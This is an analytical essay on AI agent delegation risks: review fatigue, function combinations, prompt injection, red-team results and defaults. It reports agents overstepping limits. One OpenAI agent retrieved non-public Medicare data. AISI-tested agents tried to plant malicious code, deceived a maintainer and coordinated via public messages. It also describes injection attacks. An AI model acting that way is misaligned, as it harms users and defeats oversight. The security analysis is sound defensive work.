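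A high rejection rate doesn't prove that people find more mistakes, though. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and they may be right to approve nearly all single commands, since most are routine. An agent may also fail to follow a good plan, and the plan above wouldn't reveal a wrong digit in an account number. The figures therefore support reviewing plans in addition to checking individual actions, though a machine seems better suited to checking the actions.

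Anthropic's own advice is consistent with this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) notes that the company still recommends human review before high-risk changes, such as those to production systems. Spending ten minutes on one important change is a different job from clicking through the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, so the advice can be sound even though the company's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands.

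### Trust in machines that usually work

Psychologists studied automation bias long before AI agents existed. It is the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over other information, even when that information is correct. It leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems that the machine doesn't report. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would only have reduced its power. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned them of upcoming conflicts between aircraft. When it failed near the end, considerably fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they worked without it.

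Experience only partly protects people from complacency. In a 1998 study, pilots noticed more failures than non-pilots, but both groups became complacent. In another study, adding a second crew member didn't help. People relax most when a machine has worked well for a long time and stay more alert when its reliability varies. This would explain why Anthropic's testers caught less after 50 harmless prompts.

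People may catch a smaller share of mistakes as agents improve, but the overall result can still get better. If an agent makes mistakes on 5% of tasks and its user catches 90% of them, 0.5% of tasks end up wrong. If a better agent makes mistakes on 0.5% of tasks and its user catches only half of them, 0.25% end up wrong. Even if the user stopped checking the better agent, only 0.5% of tasks would end up wrong, the same as before, and the user could spend the checking time on other work. Complacency is a serious problem mainly when the remaining mistakes are very damaging, or when people trust an agent more than its accuracy deserves.

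The testers' decline may have been a reasonable response rather than a bias. Someone who has seen 50 safe prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be safe, and these testers faced no penalty if it wasn't. In Huang and colleagues' model, people who make no errors of judgment behave the same way. Catalini and colleagues also cite a model by Athey and others (2020) in which people put less effort into gathering information when an AI frequently makes the decision. A firm may then do better to leave decisions with people, even if the AI predicts outcomes more accurately.

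The remedy depends on why people fail to check carefully. If they have too little at stake, a firm can reward them for the mistakes they find or hold them accountable for the ones they miss. In one experiment, making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. If people can't stay attentive through a long series of harmless prompts, rewards will help much less, and the firm should show them fewer prompts, limited to the more important ones.

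### Planting mistakes on purpose

A trial could distinguish between these explanations and show where human review works best. People would use an agent for several weeks on copies of their own projects, where mistakes could do no damage. The researchers would plant several mistakes per person, some in plans, some in single actions and some in finished work, and offer a randomly chosen half of the participants a substantial bonus for each one they found. They would also randomly assign people to approve every action, only plans, or only the actions that an automated reviewer flags. The researchers would then count missed mistakes, false alarms and minutes spent checking.

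If the bonus kept people from catching fewer mistakes after many prompts, incentives would be the better explanation for the decline. If they still caught fewer, attention would be the better explanation. The case for reviewing plans would be much stronger if people found most of the mistakes in them, but it would fail if they rejected many plans and still approved the faulty ones. An organization that doesn't sell agents or reviewers should run the trial. The test mistakes should include ones the agents have actually made as well as invented ones, to reveal blind spots that a reviewer shares with the agent.

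The owner can test her own checking more cheaply. Each month, someone in the workshop could change the account numbers on a few payments in the list she reviews, record which ones, and correct any she misses before the money leaves. If she caught 24 in a row, she could be 95% confident that she catches at least 88% of them, which is enough if she allows for her own mistakes. To be equally confident that she catches at least 98%, she would have to catch 149 in a row, which would take two and a half years at five a month. If she knew about the test, she would probably also read more carefully than usual.

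## How risk grows with each function an agent is given

The owner can test how well she checks payments by planting mistakes, but paying is only one of her assistant's functions. It can also read her mail, search her order book and open web pages. The risk each function adds depends partly on what the assistant could already do.

### Three near misses

Anthropic describes actions that Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped inside the company. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods, the units in which programs run on a computing cluster. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An agent that can delete things will sometimes delete the wrong ones, so a function adds risk even if the agent has no others.

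On another occasion, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the internal report on a public code-sharing site. The risk came from combining two functions, since an agent that could only read internal reports or only publish code could not have made this mistake.

Someone also asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. That role would have worked, but anyone who later gained access to it could have done far more damage than with read-only access. A function can therefore increase the loss from a stolen login even if the agent never misuses that function.

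When the owner ticks "send mail" on a settings page, she probably thinks of the assistant's own errors, such as a reply to the wrong customer. She is less likely to consider the customer list she connected last month or what a thief could do with the login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns firms that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorized to take there.

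### Eight functions, 28 pairs

An agent with *n* functions has *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs of functions. Eight functions make 28 pairs. The second function adds one pair and the eighth adds seven, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of functions.

If the owner divides the eight functions equally between two separate agents, each agent has six pairs of functions, for a total of 12. The other 16 pairs disappear because no single agent holds both functions. The number of groups of three falls even more, from 56 to 8.

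Most pairs are harmless. An assistant that can save drafts and change the calendar is hardly more dangerous than one that can do only one of these. The count measures how many combinations there are to consider, not how much risk they carry. Some of the 16 lost pairs are also why she wanted a general-purpose assistant, such as being able to read that a timber delivery is late and move it in the calendar.

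The expected loss from a takeover also grows faster than the number of functions. As an invented example, suppose each function gives attackers a 0.1% chance per year of taking over the agent and exposes the workshop to a $1,000 loss.

| | One agent with eight functions | Two agents with four each |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 28 | 12 |
| Groups of three | 56 | 8 |
| Yearly chance of takeover, per agent | 0.8% | 0.4% |
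| Loss per takeover | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected loss per year, in total | $64 | $32 |

Each new function gives attackers another way in and more to take once they are in, so in this example the expected loss from attacks is proportional to *n*², and doubling the number of functions quadruples it. The loss from the agent's own errors only doubles, and dividing the functions between two agents does not reduce it.

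The owner can do better than an equal split. If one agent has three-quarters of the takeover risk but exposes only $2,000, and the other has a quarter of the risk and exposes $6,000, the expected loss falls to $24. In practice, the owner would assign functions that involve contact with strangers to one agent and functions that involve money to the other.

Splitting the functions between two agents doesn't help if both use the owner's login, because whoever takes over one agent can use the other's functions too. It also fails if the agents can send each other free text. Suppose the mail agent writes, "Pay Hartmann's invoice to the new account below." The payment agent can't check whether the new account came from the owner or from a stranger's email. It would be safer to let the mail agent pass on only an invoice number, and have ordinary code look up the amount and account in the workshop's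 records. An attacker who controlled the mail agent could then do little more than get a genuine invoice paid early.

### Text that an agent takes for an order

Prompt injection makes combinations of functions much more dangerous than the agent's own errors would. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model receives the owner's request, a customer's email and a web page as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

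Suppose someone sends the workshop an enquiry about a table, with a line asking the assistant to forward the customer list. The assistant will read that line, though the owner may never see it. Willison distinguishes this attack, prompt injection, from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its developer's rules. Prompt injection can harm the user as well as embarrass the developer, and someone who confuses it with jailbreaking may overlook the harm to the user.

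A company might advertise that its filter stops 95% of such attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade in web security, because attackers can keep trying until something works. Unlike an agent's own mistakes, successful attacks can become more frequent when someone tries harder to cause them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%.

He considers three things especially dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send them the private data. If the agent lacks any of the three, this kind of theft fails, however easily the model is tricked, while a filter can only make it less likely.

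Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for instance by a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers making changes as well as leaking data. For example, an attacker who gets an agent to pay a false invoice can steal money without seeing any private data.

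Meta gives the example of a mail assistant, which a developer could make safer in three ways. It could read mail only from trusted senders, but the workshop gets new customers from strangers' enquiries. It could work without real data, but it would be of little use. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft. This last option would suit the owner best. If the assistant sends 300 messages a month and 12 go to new addresses, she has to approve only those 12 instead of all 300.

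The rule makes the worst attacks much harder, but an agent that follows it can still cause harm. Meta acknowledges that users may approve actions without checking them, and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or unnecessary permissions. An attacker may also take over a trusted supplier's mailbox.

### A mail assistant, one function at a time

Suppose the owner starts with an assistant that only reads her mail and adds one function each month.

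| Function added | New pairs | What it adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | 0 | Private data and strangers' text |
| Save drafts | 1 | Very little, since she reads each draft before sending it |
| Search the order book and customer list | 2 | More private data |
| Open web pages | 3 | More strangers' text, and a way for data to leave |
| Send mail | 4 | An easier way for data to leave; mistakes now reach customers |
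| Change the calendar | 5 | Wrong dates for staff and deliveries |
| Pay suppliers | 6 | Money can leave |
| Keep notes between sessions | 7 | A planted instruction can affect later work |

Mail contains private data and untrusted text, so the assistant has two of Willison's three ingredients from the first month. It gets the third, a way to send data out, when it can open web pages, because a request for a page can carry information to whoever runs the site. An owner who refused to let the assistant send messages could therefore still complete the dangerous combination without noticing.

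Software companies have made similar mistakes. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These seemingly harmless messages could give an attacker access to the user's files. In July 2026 he described a gap in the rules that limited which web pages Claude could open. Ayush Paul had used the gap to learn a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since closed it.

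The table also shows why dividing functions equally between agents can be a bad choice. An agent with only web pages and payments has one pair of functions and breaks Meta's rule, while an agent that reads mail, searches the order book and saves drafts has three pairs and follows it. The owner could reasonably give web research to a separate agent with no access to her mail, accounts or money, and copy over anything useful herself.

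Some products now let users remove one of the three ingredients. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests through which data could leave, but an injected instruction can still distort an answer. Willison likes the feature because it uses fixed rules that an attacker can't get around by manipulating the model. But he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against determined data thieves. OpenAI's security chief says the mode removes some functionality and is meant for people at higher risk.

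### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

The best recent evidence that agents can resist prompt injection comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft, financial fraud or stolen passwords.

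| Product and setting | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks off | Latest Claude models, average | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with permission checks off. If the 0.09% is an average over three models that each faced 720 attempts, it represents two successes. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test provides very little evidence of how much protection it adds. For Codex, automatic review cut successful attacks by about 70%. The 42 attacks that still succeeded must have come from at least five scenarios.

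Attacks could still succeed despite a score of zero. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). But ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If we count each of the 72 scenarios only once, attacks could succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

The comparison between the companies has further limits. Trajectory Labs gave both products its own browser connection, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI's model did worse on tasks that involved a browser than on those where tools returned text. Shortly before Anthropic published the results, OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review that could change them. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the test, but a real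 attacker would adapt to whichever product the victim used.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a more adaptive test of the automated reviewer. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so ordinary use should produce fewer misses.

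The day after Anthropic published these results, Willison wrote that he would love to believe them but wanted more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time. Willison (2026) writes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that auto mode's reviewer sometimes made matters worse by blocking Claude's command when it noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it.

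Both results could be right. Trajectory Labs measured resistance to a fixed set of injections, while Rehberger looked for anything that would work. His attack misled Claude about the files it was working with, and Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed an attacker's instructions. The 80% is Rehberger's own claim about one attack, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users come to harm. But it does show that a perfect score on 72 scenarios doesn't make an agent safe to leave alone with valuable logins. Willison agrees with Rehberger's recommendation to run unattended coding agents in an isolated environment, restrict their network access and keep credentials out of reach.

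### An assistant with few built-in limits

OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp. It can use their files, browser, email and payment services. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compared it with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found that the two had similar abilities in most respects.

ChatGPT Agent and OpenClaw differed much more in their restrictions. ChatGPT Agent asks for confirmation before it sends an email and refuses to make bank transfers. OpenClaw doesn't require approval for individual actions once the user has set its goals and permissions, and users can let it make financial transactions. It also remembers what it learns from one session to the next, while ChatGPT Agent mostly works within a single session. OpenClaw agents can also talk to other people's agents, including on a social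 network built for them, so they might pass on what they remember to a malicious agent.

Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills", add-ons written by other people. Trend Micro reports that malicious skills have appeared in OpenClaw's public collection. A skill acts with the agent's permissions, so an owner who installs one to sort receipts may also be giving a stranger access to her mail. According to Trend Micro, unvetted skills and misconfigured installations have exposed millions of records, including private messages and credentials for other services. It does not say how many of these records were misused.

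Trend Micro concludes that OpenClaw introduces no new category of risk and mainly amplifies risks that all agents share, because users can grant it any permission without a security check. This is a fairly moderate conclusion from a company that sells products for monitoring agents and so has an interest in alarming its readers. Trend Micro also says some risk would remain even if the installation were configured perfectly. That seems right for prompt injection, but narrower permissions would still limit the loss.

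### What agents did with internet access

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending had internet access but lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials.

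Researchers dispute whether an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian Medicare portal. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived copies of the site suggest it may have left the data open to visitors. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the incident would count as a hack in the normal sense. As of September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

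Either way, the agent did more than people would normally expect of research. A settings page may list "open web pages" as one function, but it covers everything a website lets visitors do. Counts of function pairs can therefore understate the risk.

OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on September 10, almost 12 weeks after the breach, and the agency didn't notice the email until the next day. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a new regulator in response. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that AI companies will have to report such incidents immediately. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review behind this plan only recommends that officials consider a reporting duty and sets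 no start date.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious incident in July, while testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given the models open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

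In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its first alert and has found no resulting real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents used access AISI had granted for another purpose and did not break out of their test environment.

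AISI warns against generalizing from a few events under unusual conditions. Some instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, which may have encouraged it to break them. But it also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. Permissions that were reasonable for an earlier agent may be too broad for a more capable one, because it can do more with them.

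The incident is also evidence against relying on splitting functions between agents. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents did reuse them. In a similar but larger incident that month, OpenAI models under test reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that the models were trying to complete a benchmark. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved.

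These agents were solving cyber challenges, and the workshop's mail assistant has much less reason to look for partners. But if the owner wants two agents to stay separate, telling them to work separately isn't enough. She should make sure they share no account, folder or website where they could leave messages.

She also has no control over other firms' agents. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes a Gradient Institute study of the risks that arise when agents from different organizations interact. Every message a supplier's agent sends to hers is untrusted content, even when she trusts the supplier.

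### Is total risk falling?

Advocates of wide delegation can reply that agents can hold more functions because each one is becoming safer. The test by Trajectory Labs supports this, as does the lack of large thefts. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way. An owner who waited for perfect safety would also give up savings.

But the number of functions can grow faster than the safeguards improve. In the earlier example, going from 8 functions to 16 raises the expected loss from takeovers from $64 to $256 a year. A reviewer that stopped 70% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, as Codex's did, would reduce that to $77, still more than with 8 functions. If safeguards made each function ten times as safe, the owner could give the agent about 25 functions before the expected loss returned to $64. The example overstates the increase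 if the functions she adds later expose less than the first ones, as calendar access probably would, and understates it if she adds the most valuable ones last.

Total losses can rise even as the success rate per attack falls, because they also depend on how many attacks people attempt and how much damage each successful one does. If the success rate falls to a tenth, but attackers try 20 times as often and each success causes three times the loss, total losses are six times as high.

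To find out whether total risk is falling, researchers would need to know how much money and data users lose each year, which functions their agents have, and how often those functions are used. Developers have most of the information about functions and their use, while banks and insurers know more about losses. A reporting duty like the one Australia is considering would reveal incidents that companies might otherwise keep to themselves. If the average user's losses fell while agents gained functions, the advocates would be right. If losses fell per action but rose per user, each function would be getting safer while delegation as a whole became riskier.

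Reported incidents alone would be misleading, because companies find more when they look harder. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a retrospective search of billions of test and training runs. An independent auditor could avoid this problem by using the same method every quarter to examine a random sample of sessions.

An experiment could directly test the value of splitting functions between agents. Volunteers would use the same eight functions on realistic test accounts for several months. Half the volunteers would use one agent for all eight, and the other half would divide them between two agents with separate logins. Professional attackers would earn a reward for each dollar they took from either group. The researchers would also record how much work each arrangement saved, since the second group would have to transfer information between its agents by hand.

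## How convenience and defaults shape what people delegate

A workshop owner connected her customer list to her AI assistant because the setup screen offered the option. She let the assistant open web pages one afternoon because a chore required it. Neither step felt like much of a decision, but a year later the assistant has eight functions and she uses it most days. A visitor who sees how often she uses it might conclude that it is worth having.

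### What growing use can prove

Heavy use of an assistant may be a sign that it is useful. Someone who has used one 400 times has seen 400 results and would probably have stopped if most of them had been useless. Curiosity is also an unlikely explanation for heavy use. According to Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week on it.

Some evidence suggests that the savings are real, too. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared a search assistant and an agent, both from the AI search company Perplexity, by finding almost identical opening requests that people had sent to each. They estimate that these tasks took 36 minutes with the agent and 269 minutes with search alone. Users were also dissatisfied less than half as often with the agent. PPC Land considers the design sound because it accounts for people giving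 agents harder jobs, but points out that Perplexity has an interest in the result. The dissatisfaction measure also misses mistakes that users haven't noticed.

Unnoticed mistakes are the main reason to doubt the visitor's conclusion. Suppose the assistant pays suppliers without anyone reviewing the payments and misdirects one in 2,000, losing $8,000 each time. Suppose also that the owner would never have made that mistake herself. Delegating saves her $2.80 per payment but loses her an average of $4. At 150 payments a month, her average net loss is $2,160 a year. But 41% of owners in her position would get through the first year without a misdirected payment. They would be $5,040 ahead and would probably recommend the arrangement to their friends.

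An agent that files 4% of invoices wrongly makes about six mistakes a month, and most of them eventually turn up in the accounts. If the owner still uses that agent after a year, it is probably worth using. Her continued use of the payment agent is much weaker evidence that it is worth using, and it would be weaker still if the losses fell on other people. That might happen if the assistant leaked the customer list and a thief used it to defraud her customers.

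First impressions of an agent aren't much help in deciding what to delegate. The participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had never used an AI agent, and they judged it generously even when it failed. One called it "worth it in every sense of the word". The study suggests that novelty may explain some of this goodwill.

### Who delegates what

Perplexity also provided the data for the first large study of what people delegate to a general-purpose agent. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analyzed hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, the company's AI browser, from July to October 2025. They counted a request as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a mail program.

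Productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing accounts made up 36% of agentic requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. People made 55% of the requests for personal purposes and 30% for work. The study left out enterprise customers, so it probably understates office use. Help with course exercises was the most common single task, at 9%. Delegating an exercise saves a student time immediately, but she may not find out what she failed to learn until the exam.

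People who could use Comet from July made nine times as many agentic requests as those who got access in October, but they had 15 weeks to make them rather than three. Per day of access, they made a little under twice as many. Even this difference may not mean that people delegate more as they gain experience, because the first group were subscribers who paid $200 a month and people selected from a waiting list, who were presumably keen from the start.

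Yang and colleagues found that in the short term users tended to stick to the same kind of task. They may have found a good use for the agent, or they may have stopped looking for others. Over a longer period, users moved from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers, which suggests they were discovering where the agent was useful.

Newer data come from OpenAI's agent Codex, whose weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared three groups of people who use Codex or ChatGPT:

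| | Individual users | Users in organizations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex recently | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of the text produced (in tokens) | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran only one agent at a time | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The three groups differ much more than we would expect if people delegated simply because the models were good enough. OpenAI's staff face no limits on how much AI they use, and the company trains them to use it. In its legal and recruiting departments, Codex's share rose from close to zero in January to about 20% in early April, then to roughly 75% within a month, during a company-wide push to adopt it. The tools were also improving, but probably not that quickly, so convenience and encouragement seem to explain much of the increase.

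People are also asking agents to do longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated these times from a small sample of accounts. Some of the increase may come from people making more requests of every kind. If long tasks stayed the same share of requests, users making five times as many requests would raise the 2.1% to about 10%. Johnston and colleagues, who are OpenAI employees or paid contractors, measured what people asked for, which may differ from what they got.

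### What OpenClaw cost its users

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, is an example of delegation that is attractive but inconvenient. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. In late January 2026, a post on the technology site Hacker News drew attention to it, and according to *Agents Unleashed* the project had 2 million visitors within days. Its users mostly wanted an assistant to manage their calendars, summarize email and send reminders.

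The software was free, but users paid a model provider for every token, and some agents ran up unexpected bills. Mac Minis sold out because so many people bought a separate computer for their agent. A separate machine could run all day and kept the agent away from their private files.

Suppose the workshop owner spends $600 on a computer, ten hours on setup and $40 a month on tokens. If her time is worth $30 an hour, the first year costs her $1,380, or 46 hours of her time. A calendar and mail assistant would have to save her almost eight minutes every day of the year to break even. A busy programmer might easily save that much, but many people don't have eight minutes of such work a day to hand over.

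*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their own experience with OpenClaw. For each post, an AI model identified what mattered to the writer and whether the writer had got it. Writers were satisfied in 77.3% of posts where they cared about the agent working on its own, 42.8% of posts about access, which includes getting the agent installed, and 35.3% of posts about what the agent consumed. People who post on Reddit about a tool aren't typical users, and those who write about a bill are usually complaining. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people liked the results and disliked the upkeep.

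Little evidence suggests that OpenClaw became an everyday tool for people without technical skills. It had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub by August, but developers use stars to bookmark projects, so the count doesn't show how many people used it. In *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, Du (2026) surveyed 436 users. Of these, 59% had a postgraduate degree and 63% were students or academics, a skew exaggerated by recruiting some of them through online AI communities. On a five-point scale, respondents agreed more strongly that OpenClaw had advantages (3.85) than that it was risky (3.18). But only people who had used OpenClaw could take part, so the survey missed anyone whom the risks had deterred from trying it.

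Ordinary users also have trouble that cheaper computing won't solve. Many participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* didn't know what the agent could do, how much detail to give it, or what they should do while it worked.

Companies now sell packaged versions of the same idea. *Work Agents* (2026) describes Claude Duet, an experimental service from October 2026 that checks a user's connected applications, prepares briefings and continues delegated tasks while the user is away. Such a service could reach many people who would never have installed OpenClaw. But a tedious installation also makes people stop and consider what they are connecting. It was a weak safeguard, since many OpenClaw users still made bad choices at that point. When connecting a mailbox takes one click, people may never consider whether the assistant needs it.

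### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's February 2026 study examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, or stretches of work, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

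The simplest explanation of the first change is growing trust. People see the agent get things right and stop checking, and some may trust it more than it deserves. Anthropic prefers to explain both changes together, as a new way of supervising. The workshop owner might inspect every cut a new apprentice makes, and a year later just walk past the bench and speak up when something looks wrong. She would still be supervising, but approving less and interrupting more.

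The interruptions suggest that some experienced users still watch the agent, since they have to be watching to interrupt it. But they are weaker evidence of close supervision than they seem. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she turns approvals off, she can stop the agent only by interrupting, so her interruptions could rise even if she supervised less overall. The averages also don't show whether the users who turn approvals off are the same ones who interrupt more. The extra interruptions might come mainly from users who still approve every action by hand.

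In Anthropic's sample, people made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of the common reasons concern getting the job done, and few seem to be attempts to prevent damage, although some corrections may have prevented it.

Experience may not be the cause. The figures on approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, and more cautious people may have used the agent less or stopped using it. Anthropic also acknowledges that approvals were on by default for new users, so part of the change may come from people finding the setting they had wanted all along.

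### Settings that nobody chose

Anthropic reported that by August, 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are the instructions an agent types at the command line. That figure includes people who clicked the button once and people who never see a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

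The button that approves similar commands in the future appears just when someone wants to get on with her work. Clicking it takes a second, so people can easily allow more than they intend. Almost half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that lets certain commands through, and in June that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allow anything that runs in Python. Since the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything, such a rule is close to a blanket permission. Anthropic gives a figure of 48% for rules this broad, but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all these users or only of those with a rule, so the true share of users is somewhere between 24% and 48%.

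On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode, with automated review, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People who never change their settings now start in this mode, while those who had already chosen another default might see a single question asking whether to switch. On October 22, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on these plans the following week.

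Defaults matter because many people never make a choice. For example, many more employees join a workplace pension if they have to opt out than if they have to sign up. Suppose that 600 of an AI agent's 1,000 users never open the settings, 250 choose automated review of its actions, and 150 choose to approve each action themselves. If manual approval is the default, 25% of users have automated review. If automated review is the default, 85% have it, even though users' preferences are the same.

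We could therefore learn very little about trust from the 85%. The share of people who switch away from each default, 25% in the first case and 15% in the second, would be more useful. Even those figures are imperfect, because people may take a default as advice and assume that the company tested the alternatives.

A default can be good even if nobody chose it. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands that its reviewer would have stopped, so someone who approves everything unread is probably safer in auto mode. Auto mode also sets aside the very broad rules, so people who have one regain a check they had switched off. People who did read each prompt are the most likely to be worse off. The safety figures that Anthropic published with the August change apply only to Claude Code, so they are a much less reliable guide to the apps in which the workshop owner would have an assistant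 write to her customers.

Products also have different defaults. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, notes that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Perplexity's Comet carries on by itself once a user has started it. Two people with the same task and the same attitude to risk could delegate very different amounts just because one preferred Perplexity's search.

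### Firms that take some autonomy back

Larger firms usually have someone whose job is to make these choices, and some of them seem to be getting more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents said they already let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building towards this within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

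The fall is large for a single month. VentureBeat surveyed 140 people in August, about 118 of them at organizations with agents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but both surveys relied on separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. August's group contained more people with the final say over AI purchases, but that doesn't explain the change, because the share among those people alone fell from 88% to 61%.

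The wording also matters because, in August, 32% already allowed such changes and 24% were working towards allowing them, so the fall may reflect firms shelving plans more than withdrawing permissions. The survey doesn't establish why firms became more cautious, but one possible reason is that AI had failed after passing tests. Among respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

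Gartner (2026) predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after something has gone wrong. A firm might demote an agent by requiring approval for actions it used to take alone. Gartner sells advice on the subject, and no survey has yet confirmed the forecast. When Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in mid-2025, 75% were at least piloting some kind of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. Unless the forecast uses a looser definition of "autonomous", many more firms will have to adopt such agents before 40% can demote them.

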